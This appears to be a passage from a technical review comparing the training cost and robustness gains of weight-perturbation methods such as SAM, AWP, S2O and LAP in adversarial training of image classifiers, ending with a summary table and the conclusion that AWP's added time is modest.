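Mixed noise averages a gradient at noisy weights with one at the original weights, so in ordinary training it needs two passes per step, as SAM does. But its two passes don't depend on each other, so two processors can run them at the same time. SAM's passes must run in sequence because the first determines the weights used in the second.

Li and colleagues list mixed noise as needing twice the computation of plain training but the same training time, and SAM as needing twice as much of both. These are nominal multiples rather than measured timings, and they assume spare hardware. On a single processor that is already fully occupied, mixed noise would take about as long as SAM because it needs as much computation.

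Adversarial training changes the advantage because the trainer also has to attack the images. Li and colleagues' standard version computes its two gradients on different batches. With PGD-10, each batch needs its own attack, so a step takes 22 passes, compared with 12 for AWP. Two processors working in parallel could finish the step in the time of 11 passes, but the total computation would still be nearly twice AWP's.

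If both gradients use the same batch, the trainer attacks the images once instead of twice. This takes 12 passes in total, the same as AWP. Only the last two passes can run in parallel, which saves at most a twelfth of the time. Sharing a batch barely lowered accuracy in ordinary training, so this version seems more sensible to try in adversarial training.

### Making the ascent step cheaper

Du and colleagues reduced SAM's cost in two ways. The first perturbs only some of the weights. At each step, every weight has a probability $\beta$ of being included, and the method divides the included perturbations by $\beta$, so the average perturbation stays the same:

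$$v_i = \frac{m_i}{\beta}\,\hat v_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } \beta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat v_i$ is SAM's usual perturbation of weight $i$. With $\beta = 0.6$, the method leaves out 40% of the weights, but training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was only 10% faster than with SAM. The backward pass runs from the output to the input, so it has to go through a layer to reach earlier layers, even if it needs few of that layer's weight gradients.

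The method also saves computation by calculating the update from only the images whose loss rose most after the weights were perturbed, usually half the batch. Together, the two changes cut SAM's overhead relative to plain training from 97% to 41%, with training processing 2,409 images per second. Accuracy was 96.56%, compared with 96.52% for SAM. On ImageNet, where the method kept 70% of each batch, the overhead was 57% for a ResNet-50.

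Du and colleagues' experiments use ordinary training, and the savings would be proportionally smaller in adversarial training. Perturbing fewer weights saved about a fifth of a pass per step, and both changes together saved a little over half a pass. If these savings carried over, they would reduce the computation for AWP with PGD-10 by less than 2% and about 5%, respectively.

Dropping images from the update also seems less worthwhile when the trainer has already run ten passes to attack them. The remaining images tend to have high losses, and training more heavily on hard images could worsen robust overfitting.

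Another approach reuses perturbations from earlier steps. These were computed on other images, so reusing them may lose much of the benefit, as swapping batches did for SAM.

LAP, the layer-aware version of AWP for single-step attacks, has been tested in adversarial training. It needs only two passes per step, the same as plain single-step training, because one backward pass supplies both of its gradients. Its weight direction is less exact because it is computed on the images before the attack step changes them, but LAP still beat its random-direction version. Noise therefore saves little or no compute compared with this kind of ascent step, even in single-step training, where it needs fewer passes than ordinary AWP.

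The same shortcut could work with PGD-10. The backward pass in the last attack step could also supply the weight gradient, so AWP would take about 11 passes instead of 12. The gradient would be computed on images one small step short of their final form, but this might do little harm, since AWP seems to need only a rough direction of increasing loss.

### Measured times and robustness gains

The penalties inspired by random weights take longer than AWP, although they avoid its ascent step. S2O, the penalty on correlated weights, raised the time per epoch by 19%, from 309 to 368 seconds, for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The increase was 21% on CIFAR-100 and 17% on SVHN. Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, S2O adds about 3.3 hours to a 17.2-hour run.

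Jin and colleagues also tried a faster version of S2O that computes the penalty from attacked images only. It took 340 seconds per epoch, which halved the overhead, and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.09 points. Clean accuracy fell by 0.76 points, which removed most of S2O's gain on clean images.

The Taylor penalties take more time and memory. On a WideResNet, the first-order penalty raised TRADES's time per epoch from 1,666 to 2,161 seconds, and adding the second-order penalty raised it to 2,362. Memory use grew from 12,875 to 20,629 and then 26,409 megabytes, about double the original. Jin and colleagues list the extra time and memory as a limitation. Over 200 epochs, both penalties together add almost 39 hours on one A100 graphics card. The second-order penalty accounts for about 11 of those hours and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 points.

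The table compares each method with the same training without it. The timings come from different machines, so only the percentages are comparable. The single-step results use an image perturbation limit of 16/255 instead of 8/255.

| Training | Added method | Extra passes | Extra time by count | Measured extra time | Robust accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SAM | 1 | 100% | 97% | |
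| Ordinary | Efficient SAM | | | 41% | |
| PGD-10 | Random noise | 0 | 0% | | About 0 points (PGD-20) |
| PGD-10 | AWP | 1 | 9% | About 8% | 2.6 points (PGD-20) |
| PGD-10 | S2O | | | 19% | 2.3 points (PGD-20) |
| TRADES | AWP | 2 | 17% | | 3.2 points (AutoAttack) |
| TRADES | Taylor penalties | | | 42% | 1.2 points (AutoAttack) |
| Single-step | AWP | 1 | 50% | | 0 points (AutoAttack) |
| Single-step | LAP, random direction | 0 | 0% | | 11.2 points (AutoAttack) |
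| Single-step | LAP, gradient direction | 0 | 0% | | 15.7 points (AutoAttack) |

With PGD-10, AWP gained slightly more than S2O for less than half the added training time. With TRADES, AWP gained more than twice as much as the Taylor penalties, with less than half their estimated overhead. Anyone with enough compute for ten attack steps on every image almost always has enough for one ascent step on the weights, so the added training time is a weak reason to avoid AWP in multi-step adversarial training.
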